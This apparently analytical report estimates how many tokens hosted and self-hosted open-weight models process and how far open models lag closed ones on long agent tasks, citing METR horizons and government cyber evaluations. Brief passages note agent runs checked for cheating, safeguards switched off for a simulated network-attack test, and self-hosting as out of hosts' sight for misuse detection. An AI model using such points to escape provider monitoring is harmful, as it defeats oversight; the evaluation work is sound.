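Two outside estimates are of similar size. OpenRouter's chief operating officer said in June that it had about 1% of the world's model use, when it was processing 4 trillion tokens a day, which implies about 400 trillion a day worldwide. Menlo's estimate of 2,900 trillion open-model tokens a month, at 19% of enterprise use, implies about 500 trillion a day for enterprises alone. The second figure is near the top of the range for API and agent use, but Menlo may have calculated its token estimate from spending and prices, which would give it the same weaknesses as the estimate for Anthropic.

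At 30 trillion tokens a day, OpenRouter handles about 3–6% of all hosted use, or 5–11% of API and agent use. That sample would be large enough if it were random, but OpenRouter's customers chose a service for switching between models. Its open-weight share of about two-thirds is therefore weak evidence about the other 90% or so of API and agent use. If 19% of those other tokens went to open-weight models, as Menlo estimates for enterprises, the open-weight share of all API and agent use would be only 21–24%.

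Fireworks' volume gives another estimate of the open-weight share, one that doesn't depend on gateways or surveys. Fireworks has between 8% and 36% of the API and agent use in the table, excluding China. Nearly all of its traffic is open-weight, and adding the missing hosts would increase the open-weight share. The range includes both Menlo's 19% and the 31% that Databricks counted, so it is too wide to favor either, but OpenRouter's two-thirds is well above it.

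Agents' share of the total is harder to estimate. If they use 60–80% of API and agent tokens, roughly the range that Vercel's tool-call data and OpenRouter's classification suggest, hosted agents process between 160 trillion and 470 trillion tokens a day. The true number could be higher because of subscription agents, since the percentages come from the gateways.

At these volumes, self-hosted models would need to process 30–65 trillion tokens a day, a ninth as many as hosted services do, to account for a tenth of all API and agent use by tokens. That is as much as all of OpenRouter's traffic, and possibly twice as much.

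## Evidence on self-hosted models

No company meters self-hosted use, so the evidence is indirect and comes from downloads, internet scans, hardware costs and chip ownership. It suggests that self-hosted models process between 0.3 trillion and 30 trillion tokens a day, or from almost none to about a tenth of all API and agent use.

### Downloads

Most people who download model weights get them from Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than 3 million models. Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in 2026 up to August (TNW, *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*). Google's models had 418 million and Meta's had 227 million (Fortune, 2026). Alibaba claims 3 billion for Qwen, which may include downloads from earlier years and from its own site, ModelScope.

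*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models, excluding those that can't write text. It counts 2.04 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. About three-quarters of these downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The table shows the most downloaded model of each size on 23 May.

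| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3 0.6B | 108 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL 2B | 207 million |
| 7–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 152 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 68 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | 22 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 38 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 million |

Hugging Face counts a "download" each time someone's software requests a particular file, which need not contain the model's weights. For most models the file is config.json, a short list of settings, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. The count includes requests that only check the file without fetching it. Software for loading models often makes such a request to see whether its saved copy is current, so one copy on one computer can add many downloads.

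Automated builds inflate download counts much further. When programmers change their code, a server often rebuilds and tests the program, and each test may download the model again. A company that runs such a test 100 times a day adds 3,000 downloads a month without using the model for real work. Small models are quicker to download and test, so automated builds inflate their counts the most. Lambert and Brand find that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion.

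Hugging Face's download counts miss some use. A bank could download a large model once, copy it to its own servers and run it for thousands of employees, and Hugging Face would record a single download. Cloud companies also keep saved copies for their customers. Hugging Face's totals exclude downloads from ModelScope and from Ollama's own library. Ollama lists a count beside each model, but it doesn't show how often people use the model after downloading it.

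Download counts are a poor guide to how much a model is used. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 had similar totals by May 2026, at 20.6 million and 24.8 million. But on OpenRouter, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 together processed up to 75.6% of open-model tokens in June 2025, while no Meta model was among the ten most used open models in August 2025. This comparison uses hosted traffic, but there is no reason to expect downloads to predict self-hosted use any better.

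The Llama total is also odd because it counts downloads of the base model, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version, which most people would deploy, had only 3.9 million downloads. Many of the base model's 20.6 million downloads were therefore probably automated. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, by contrast, had few downloads but reached 27.2% of OpenRouter's open-model tokens within about a month of its release.

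Downloads of the largest models also can't all be working copies. R1 needs at least eight data-centre graphics processors, so 24.8 million working copies would need about 200 million. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 21 million Nvidia H100 processors, according to *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026).

Researchers still use downloads because they have little else. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues released Hugging Face's download history for 2020 to 2025, and their paper *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) calls downloads the closest available proxy for adoption. Lambert and Brand find that downloads and other usage data show the same trends, such as the rise of Chinese models. This agreement makes downloads reasonable evidence of which model families are gaining users, but it doesn't allow anyone to convert downloads into tokens.

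Downloads are a particularly poor guide to capable agent activity. Models with more than 70 billion parameters received 3% of the downloads measured in 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026), and no model published that year was among the 25 most downloaded. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts text into numbers for searching, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months, but it can't generate text and so can't run an agent.

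### Scans for exposed model servers

An internet scan can directly find self-hosted models only if their operators have made them reachable from the internet. Ollama by default accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for these open servers with Censys, a company that scans the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in early 2026, reports that 293 days of scanning recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries.

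Most of the hosts were short-lived. More than a third appeared only once, while a steady population of about 23,000 (13%) appeared more than 100 times and produced 76% of the observations. If the researchers identified hosts by internet address, as scanners usually do, the total number of hosts counts some computers several times, because broadband companies change their customers' addresses.

The models were mostly small. The most common size was 8–14 billion parameters, on 26% of hosts, followed closely by 1–3 billion and 4–7 billion. Llama was the most common family by number of hosts, observations and days, ahead of Qwen2 and Gemma2. Of the compression formats observed, 72% stored each weight in four bits instead of the usual sixteen, which cuts the memory a model needs by about three-quarters.

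About 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling. This is better read as the share that could run an agent than the share that did, because many models support tool calling as released, and a server can advertise it even if nobody has ever attached a tool. The figure is therefore weak evidence for SentinelLABS's interpretation that operators have connected the models to outside systems. A smaller group of 5,000 hosts combined high capability with steady availability, and these were online 87% of the time on average.

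The scan also provides some evidence about the operators' identities. In one classification, 32% of the hosts were on networks run by large cloud companies. The operators of those hosts were self-hosting on rented processors, so a cloud company would still have their customer accounts. Another 32% of the hosts were on home and telecom networks. The researchers couldn't classify the networks of 16–19% of hosts, depending on the method.

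Even if these servers ran constantly, they would process far fewer tokens than OpenRouter. If all 23,000 persistent hosts generated 50 tokens a second, they would produce about 0.1 trillion tokens a day. If output were 5% of their total tokens and input the rest, they would process 2 trillion tokens a day, a fifteenth of OpenRouter's traffic. Actual use must be far lower, since few home computers run a model continuously.

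The scan's main gap is that it misses servers closed to the public internet, including those of every Ollama user who kept the default setting and every company that accepts requests only from its own network. SentinelLABS also looked only for Ollama, whereas companies with large clusters tend to use other programs, such as vLLM. The scan is therefore least likely to find the models most relevant to capable agents. It also predates the strongest open-weight agent models, which came out in mid-2026.

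### Hardware and cost

A self-hoster's choice of model depends mainly on memory, because a model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the processors' memory. Three models released in 2026 differ widely in how much memory they need.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | Eight of the newest data-centre processors, or 32 H100s |
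| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | About 408 GB at four bits per weight | Two Mac Studios |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | Under 20 GB | One consumer graphics card |

Vendors disagree about whether Kimi K3 fits on a single server, mostly because they are considering different servers. Yotta Labs (2026) advises against trying it on eight processors with 192 GB each, which together have 1,536 GB, less than the weights alone need. AMD sells a processor with 288 GB, and eight of those have 2,304 GB, enough for the weights and the text the model is working on. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports running K3's successor, which is the same size, on eight Nvidia processors with about that much memory in total.

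Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for serving K3 to customers, which is more than the minimum needed to fit the model. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports tests by vLLM's developers in which 16 of Nvidia's newest processors gave each user 118 tokens a second. The speed rose to 370 tokens a second when a faster method guessed several tokens ahead and K3 checked the guesses.

Muse Spark Open needs much less. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that Meta's model runs on two Mac Studios, desktop computers that an individual can buy. They are much slower than data-centre processors, however, so two might serve one programmer well but not a whole company. Muse Glimmer, also from Meta, would normally need about 55 GB. SiliconANGLE reports that Meta compressed it to under 20 GB and found little or no loss on agent tasks.

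The smaller models are also less capable. Mozilla found that in September the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader on a general test index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor scored 23 points below. The best open model of any size was three points below. Mozilla probably assumed a server with less memory than the newest ones have. If the best open model was Kimi K3, an organisation with the newest eight-processor server could run it, so the ten-point gap may apply mainly to people with older hardware.

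Cost is harder to reduce, because a rented cluster costs the same whether it is busy or idle. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, or $1,536 a day. Suppose this cluster can process 10,000 tokens a second (an invented figure), counting input and output, or 864 million a day. Suppose also that each programmer gives an agent 50 tasks a day at 72,000 tokens each, the size of PitchBook's typical task.

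| Who uses the cluster | Tokens a day | Share of capacity used | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five programmers | 18 million | 2% | $85.33 |
| Fifty programmers | 180 million | 21% | $8.53 |
| A host with many customers | 518 million | 60% | $2.96 |

The five programmers pay about 29 times as much per token as the host. A faster cluster would lower all three costs, but the ratios between them depend only on how much of the cluster's capacity each party uses. The fifty programmers can't use much more of it, because they work at roughly the same time and leave the cluster idle overnight. A host can fill those hours with customers in other time zones.

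A host also needs many simultaneous requests to reach high speeds. To write one token, the processors must read the weights it uses from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. If 100 customers need a token at the same moment, one reading can serve several of them. But K3 uses only 16 of its 896 groups of weights, called experts, for each token, and different customers' tokens often need different experts, so a small company has too few requests to share many readings.

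Self-hosting a small model looks cheaper, at least for someone who already owns a graphics card. If the computer uses 400 watts, generates 50 tokens a second and processes the input in half a minute, PitchBook's task would take four and a half minutes and use less than half a cent of electricity at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. The same task would have cost 1.2 cents on DeepSeek's V4 Flash at its launch price.

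But the saving is so small that a new $2,000 card running 50 tasks a day would take more than 14 years to pay for itself. Mozilla recorded DeepSeek raising its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August. If the hosted task now cost three times as much, the card would still take about three and a half years to pay for itself. People who buy hardware to run their own models must usually have another reason, such as privacy, working offline or avoiding a host's rules.

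Very large, steady users are the exception, because a company that could keep a cluster busy day and night would have costs close to a host's and wouldn't pay the host's profit margin. A few such companies could process more tokens than millions of hobbyists, and they wouldn't show up in download counts or scans.

### Who owns the chips

Chip ownership sets a rough upper limit on self-hosting. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. If the world total was 21.3 million H100-equivalents, everyone else owned about 6.2 million.

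The number of tokens these chips could process in a day is

tokens per day = chips × operations per second × fraction of peak speed achieved × 86,400 ÷ operations per token

An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision. Each token needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every weight involved. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it needs about 208 billion operations. If the chips average 10% of their peak speed over a day, including idle time, the result is

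6.2 million × 1,979 trillion × 0.1 × 86,400 ÷ 208 billion ≈ 510 trillion tokens a day

OpenAI's figures suggest a lower ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's API was processing about 20 trillion tokens a day in March. That is about 12 million tokens a day per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the other owners' chips would process about 73 trillion tokens a day. The true ceiling is higher, because OpenAI also uses its chips for ChatGPT and research.

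Even 73 trillion is more than the 30–65 trillion that self-hosted models would need for a tenth of API and agent use. There are therefore enough chips for a large amount of self-hosting, but most of them are probably used for other things. According to Epoch AI, specialised AI cloud companies are probably the most important owners after the big five. Much of their capacity goes to model developers and other cloud companies. CoreWeave, the largest of them, had 850 megawatts of data centres, enough for 600,000 H100s at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment.

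Chinese companies owned another 1.16 million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. It is unclear how they divide these between services they sell and models they run for themselves. Removing both groups leaves about 4.4 million. That remainder includes smaller cloud companies, research laboratories and AI developers such as xAI, so ordinary companies running open-weight models have only part of it.

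The limit isn't strict, because Epoch AI attributes chips to their owners. Processors that self-hosters rent from Amazon therefore count as Amazon's. Gaming graphics cards and Macs probably aren't in the data. By Cuofano's figures, world capacity grew 8.5-fold between early 2024 and the end of 2025, and at the same pace it would have roughly tripled again by November 2026. The limit is useful mainly for checking that an estimate doesn't require more chips than exist.

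### A range for self-hosted volume

Any estimate has to rely on assumptions about how many machines run self-hosted models and how heavily each one is used. The table separates personal computers from servers because they run very different models.

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers running models on a typical day | 1 million | 10 million |
| Tokens per computer per day | 50,000 | 500,000 |
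| **Personal computers, tokens per day** | **0.05 trillion** | **5 trillion** |
| H100-equivalents running self-hosted models | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Tokens per H100-equivalent per day | 5 million | 50 million |
| **Servers, tokens per day** | **0.25 trillion** | **25 trillion** |
| **Total, tokens per day** | **0.3 trillion** | **30 trillion** |

The number of personal computers is the least certain assumption. The scan found about 23,000 persistent hosts, so a million computers would mean about one in 43 was persistently exposed, and 10 million would mean one in 435. Operators have to change a setting to expose their computers, so either share is possible. As for usage, 50,000 tokens is less than the strongest local model in *OmniStepBench* uses on one agent task, and 500,000 is enough for about eight tasks. Many of these computers probably run only short chats.

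For servers, the low estimate of 50,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.2% of world capacity at the end of 2025, and the high estimate of 500,000 would be 2.3%. The high estimate is generous, given how few large companies in VentureBeat's survey were considering their own clusters. The lower rate of use, 5 million tokens a day, is close to the rate for the fifty programmers in the cost example. The higher rate, 50 million, would require busier machines, smaller models or faster software.

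At the top of the range, self-hosted models would process as many tokens as OpenRouter. That would be about 10% of API and agent use if hosted use was at the low end of its own range. At the bottom, self-hosted models would account for about 0.05%. The geometric midpoint of the range is 3 trillion tokens a day, or a little under 1%. Reaching 10% would require all four assumptions to be near their high values, so a share of a few percent or less is more likely.

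The estimate includes chat and automated processing as well as agents. Most of the tokens from personal computers would come from models much less capable than the best, since the best model on one graphics processor was 23 index points behind the leading model. Nearly all capable self-hosted agents would therefore run on servers, which process 0.25–25 trillion tokens a day in this estimate. A few very large companies could change that figure substantially. At 50 million tokens a day per chip, a single company with 100,000 H100-equivalents would add 5 trillion, more than the central estimate for everyone combined.

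## The capability gap on long tasks

In 2026 the best open-weight models, which were the best that anyone could self-host, were about four to nine months behind the best closed models, depending on the test. The length of task that new models can finish grows so quickly that this lag probably means the best closed model can do tasks two to five times as long as the best open-weight model can. The gap is wider for operators who can't afford to run the largest open-weight models.

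### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses expert estimates.

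METR then gives each task to an agent six times and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, the shorter length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. For Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from November 2025, the 50% horizon was just under an hour and the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, which makes k close to 1.

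A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and agents that succeed usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons probably overstate how much of a real job an agent can do. METR's professionals are new to each task, so an employee who already knows the project would need less time. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole.

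### The latest horizons

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR's data in October gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a time horizon of about 4.9 hours (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours). Mozilla gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks, and METR (2026) described its set as nearly saturated in a February progress report. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Those tasks probably can't measure any closed model since then that improved on Mythos Preview.

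The latest open-weight model in METR's log is Kimi K2 Thinking. As of early October 2026, METR had published no time horizon for DeepSeek V3.2 or V4 Pro, for GLM 5, 5.1, 5.2 or 5.3, or for Kimi K2.5, K2.6 or K3. These include all the open-weight models that customers began paying to use for serious agent work in mid-2026. METR doesn't promise to test every notable model, and open-weight models take extra work because METR must find a host that runs them correctly and keeps no record of METR's private tasks.

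METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models were weaker on work that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Some long tasks may therefore be beyond both closed and open-weight models.

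### Two estimates of about four months

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Epoch AI fits a capability score for each model and a difficulty score for each benchmark to the observed results, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed ones. The average lag in Epoch AI's previous comparison, in October 2025, was three months.

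The lag of any single model is much less certain. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI (2026). Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model on the list to pass that score, five months earlier. But the confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the low end it would be more than eight months behind, since GPT-5 had passed 148.4 in August 2025, and at the high end it would be ahead of GPT-5.5. Some of this error affects all models equally, so the comparison between models is more certain than the interval suggests.

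Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months by fitting trends to METR's horizons. This agrees closely with Epoch AI's estimate, but it depends on open-weight models that METR tested no later than November 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking was further behind, with a horizon about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier.

Mozilla also found that open-weight models' horizons were doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. That projection is weak because METR's log has no open-weight model from 2026, and the average lag on Epoch AI's index grew slightly over the same period.

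### From months to task length

If an open-weight model today matches the best closed model of L months ago, and closed models' horizons double every D months, the best closed model can now do tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L/D)

With Mozilla's figures this is 2^(4.4/5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. The closed model's 50% horizon is about 1.7 times as long.

A shorter doubling time gives a larger factor, and published estimates differ a lot. METR (2026) cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 by almost a fifth, from 109 days to 89, after revising its set of tasks. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates tenfold growth a year from the same data, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months.

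| Closed models' horizons double every | Factor for a 3-month lag | Factor for a 4.4-month lag | Factor for a 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 89 days | 2.0 | 2.8 | 8.4 |

Mozilla's lag and doubling time come from the same fit, so strictly, changing one should change the other. If the measured horizons differ by a factor of 1.74 and closed models' horizons double every 89 days, the lag is only 2.3 months. Epoch AI's four-month lag comes from a separate index, so it can be combined with the 89-day doubling time, which gives a 2.6-fold difference in horizons.

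### Private and public benchmarks

The lag is longer on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. In a comparison of 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, open-weight models were 8–10 months behind on the eight private ones and 4–6 months behind on the nine public ones. The comparison counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each score threshold on a benchmark, with thresholds usually set five percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The lag was shortest around that time and has grown since on both kinds of benchmark.

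The likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models train more heavily on material resembling the public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. If so, the lag on real work could be even longer than on private benchmarks, because developers also train on the general kinds of task found in them.

One objection is that hosting errors lower open-weight models' scores, mainly on private benchmarks. Testers with secret questions often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use third-party hosts that promise to keep no data. These hosts can introduce errors that make a model slightly worse without anyone noticing. The method also slightly favours closed models, because many benchmarks test more of them, which raises the chance that one passes a threshold early by luck.

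The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided the hosting problem in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by downloading the model's weights and running them on servers it rented. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the setup, then tested the model on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repair tasks, and on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

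| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |

GLM 5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 behind on the private one, so faulty hosting can't be the whole explanation. But the private test is harder, and a harder test can spread models further apart. Comparing odds of success, as CAISI does in its overall scores, partly corrects for this. GLM 5.2's odds differ from GPT-5.5's by a factor of 1.4 on the public test and 5.0 on the private one, and from Opus 4.8's by a factor of 2.2 on both. The difference between the public and private results therefore depends on which closed model GLM 5.2 is compared with, and two tests are too few to establish how large it is.

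CAISI found that GLM 5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. Cloutier and colleagues also found a six-month lag using a different set of tests, most of which they ran themselves. Z.ai had placed GLM 5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found that it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

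### How far behind Kimi K3 was

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, many people took it as evidence that the gap had closed. The newsletter Interconnects put the lag at "say 3-5 months", down from a disputed six to nine months. K3 ranked third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Mozilla, it scored 88.3 to Sol's 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents working at the command line.

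The size of the gap depends heavily on the index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) placed K3 1.2–1.6 months behind the US frontier on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4–5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Agent tests and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Moonshot also reported its most favourable results in these areas. K3 did worse at advanced mathematics, where it was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. The ECI is the better measure of general ability, but the Artificial Analysis index has more relevant tests for an estimate about agents.

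Neither index contains many tasks that take a person more than a day. K3 was further behind on the longer tests with results. On FrontierSWE, a test of demanding software-engineering work, it scored 81.2 against Fable 5's 86.6. That gap is modest, and Mozilla warns that developers ran most of these tests themselves. Two governments found a much larger gap in cybersecurity.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested agents on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.) On average, GLM 5.2 reached step 11, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

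A 1.74-fold difference in horizons would predict a much closer result. If a closed model succeeds 65% of the time on a 20-hour task and k is 1, its horizon is 37 hours. An open-weight model with a horizon of 21 hours would succeed about half the time, which would give it a 1% chance of doing as badly as K3 did. This is one task in one field, but it suggests that 1.74 is too low for long cyberattacks. The testers had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what the models can do rather than what ordinary customers can get them to do.

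UK AISI (2026) results for GLM 5.2 also point to a wider gap on longer tasks. On narrow cyber tasks, GLM 5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On simulated networks that take longer to attack, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was released seven months earlier. UK AISI had measured a larger gap of 6–10 months for earlier open-weight models.

### Results since September

The gap appears to have widened again during the autumn. In September, Mozilla reported that the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, was 11 or 12 points behind in early December. Some of this increase is probably real, since developers of closed models released stronger ones in between. But K3.1 Pro's score of 46 or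 47 looks too low to be on the same scale as K3's earlier result. Artificial Analysis has probably changed its tests, so the two gaps may not be comparable.

On a different index, which tracks capability gains across releases, K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind closed models.

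Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking over the long term. Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight developers take half as long in each successive period to match the model that began it. Matching the first reasoning model took 8.5 months, and matching Opus 4.5, the first reliable agent model, took 4.8. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, however, the lag has grown since early 2025. Both findings can be true, because matching the first model of a period is easier than matching the best model available at the time. Cloutier and colleagues also report that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work.

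Access to American models and chips could matter more than either trend. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. Interconnects suggests such extraction contributed relatively little to K3. If the committee is right, better protection of closed models would widen the gap. EconoTimes reported that limits on computing power might delay Z.ai's GLM 5.5, expected in November, until 2027.

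### Which work needs a closed model

Mozilla concludes that both kinds of model can do tasks under eight hours, only closed models can do tasks between eight and twelve hours, and neither can do longer ones. Its own ratio of 1.74 makes the middle band slightly wider, starting at 6.9 hours (12 ÷ 1.74). The cutoffs are also much less sharp than this suggests. The next table applies the success curve to horizons of 12 and 6.9 hours, with k = 1 for both models.

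| Time a person needs | Closed model succeeds | Open-weight model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 87% |
| 3 hours | 80% | 70% |
| 7 hours | 63% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 37% |
| 24 hours | 33% | 22% |

Customers who need an agent to succeed half the time need a closed model for tasks that take between 6.9 and 12 hours. Those who need it to succeed 80% of the time need a closed model for tasks of 1.7 to 3 hours, and neither model is reliable enough for them on longer tasks. On one-hour tasks, the open-weight model is good enough for most purposes, but it fails 13% of the time, compared with 8% for the closed model. This helps explain why customers pay more for closed models on work that matters to them.

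Retrying can make up some of the difference if the operator can tell when an attempt has failed. Two independent attempts at a 12-hour task would raise the open-weight model's success rate from 37% to 60%, above the closed model's rate for one attempt. But models tend to fail at the same tasks again. If an open-weight model always fails at a third of the tasks near its horizon, as GPT-5 did, retrying cannot raise its success rate on tasks of that length above two-thirds.

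The band of tasks that require a closed model also moves. Opus 4.6 reached a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. With a lag of 4.4 months, open-weight models would have reached it in mid-June, around the time Z.ai released GLM 5.2, and with a lag of nine months, in early November. So by December a 12-hour task probably no longer required a closed model. If closed horizons continued to double every 5.5 months after February, the band would by then have moved to tasks of roughly 24 to 42 hours, although METR's older tasks can't be used to confirm horizons that long.

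How long a newly possible task stays in the band depends on how soon open-weight models will match today's best closed model. That wait can be longer than the usual estimates of the lag, which measure how long ago closed models first had the abilities open-weight models have now. scaling01 forecast that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Claude Mythos Preview in late December 2026, nearly nine months after its release, even though K3 was only about five months behind by the usual measure.

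Probably only a small share of agent tasks need a closed model at any one time, because most tasks are short. The share could be much larger if measured by how long the work would take a human. Suppose a company gives its agents a thousand one-hour tasks and ten 30-hour tasks, and only the 30-hour tasks need a closed model. Those tasks make up 1% of the total number but 23% of the hours.

For everything below the band, customers choose on price, convenience and reliability. The House committee says American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models for their near-frontier performance, their cost and the ability to customise them. Companies evidently adopt these models without waiting for them to become the best.

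### The best model an operator can run

All these comparisons use the best open-weight model available at the time, which few self-hosters can run. K3 and K3.1 Pro need data-centre hardware, and a model that fits on a single consumer graphics card is much further behind.

Epoch AI's scores give a rough measure of how far open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones. In February 2026, Alibaba's service offered a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters. At four bits per weight, a model of that size takes up about 18 gigabytes, so it fits on a good consumer graphics card. It scored 144.9, which OpenAI's o3 had exceeded ten months earlier, in April 2025. Kimi K2.5, a far larger open-weight model released in January 2026, was about six months behind on the same measure. The scores are so uncertain that either lag could be wrong by several months.

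With a ten-month lag, the closed model's horizon is 3.5 times as long as the small model's if horizons double every 5.5 months, and 5.7 times as long if they double every four. When the best closed model had a 12-hour horizon, an operator with one graphics card would have had one of two to three and a half hours. That operator would also have to wait most of a year to run a task that the closed model had just become able to do. Even these estimates may be optimistic, because the small model's score comes from general benchmarks, and open-weight models have done worse on long tasks than on short ones.

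Because the most capable open-weight models are so large, agents built on them tend to run on hosted services, even though anyone may download the weights. A programmer who needs K3 for a day-long task will usually run it through an account with Moonshot or a host such as Fireworks. Organisations with their own modern servers are the exception. They could run K3.1 Pro privately twelve days after hosted customers got access, when Moonshot released the weights.

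## Where the models ran in reported misuse

Threat reports, which companies publish after investigating misuse, cover only harmful agents, whereas counts of tokens, spending and tasks weight harmful and harmless agents equally. In reports from 2025 and 2026, offenders mostly used hosted models, especially Claude. Only one well-documented operation used self-hosted weights to carry out its attacks. A host can see misuse only on its own service, so these reports probably understate the self-hosted share of misuse, perhaps by a lot.

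### Reported cases in each place

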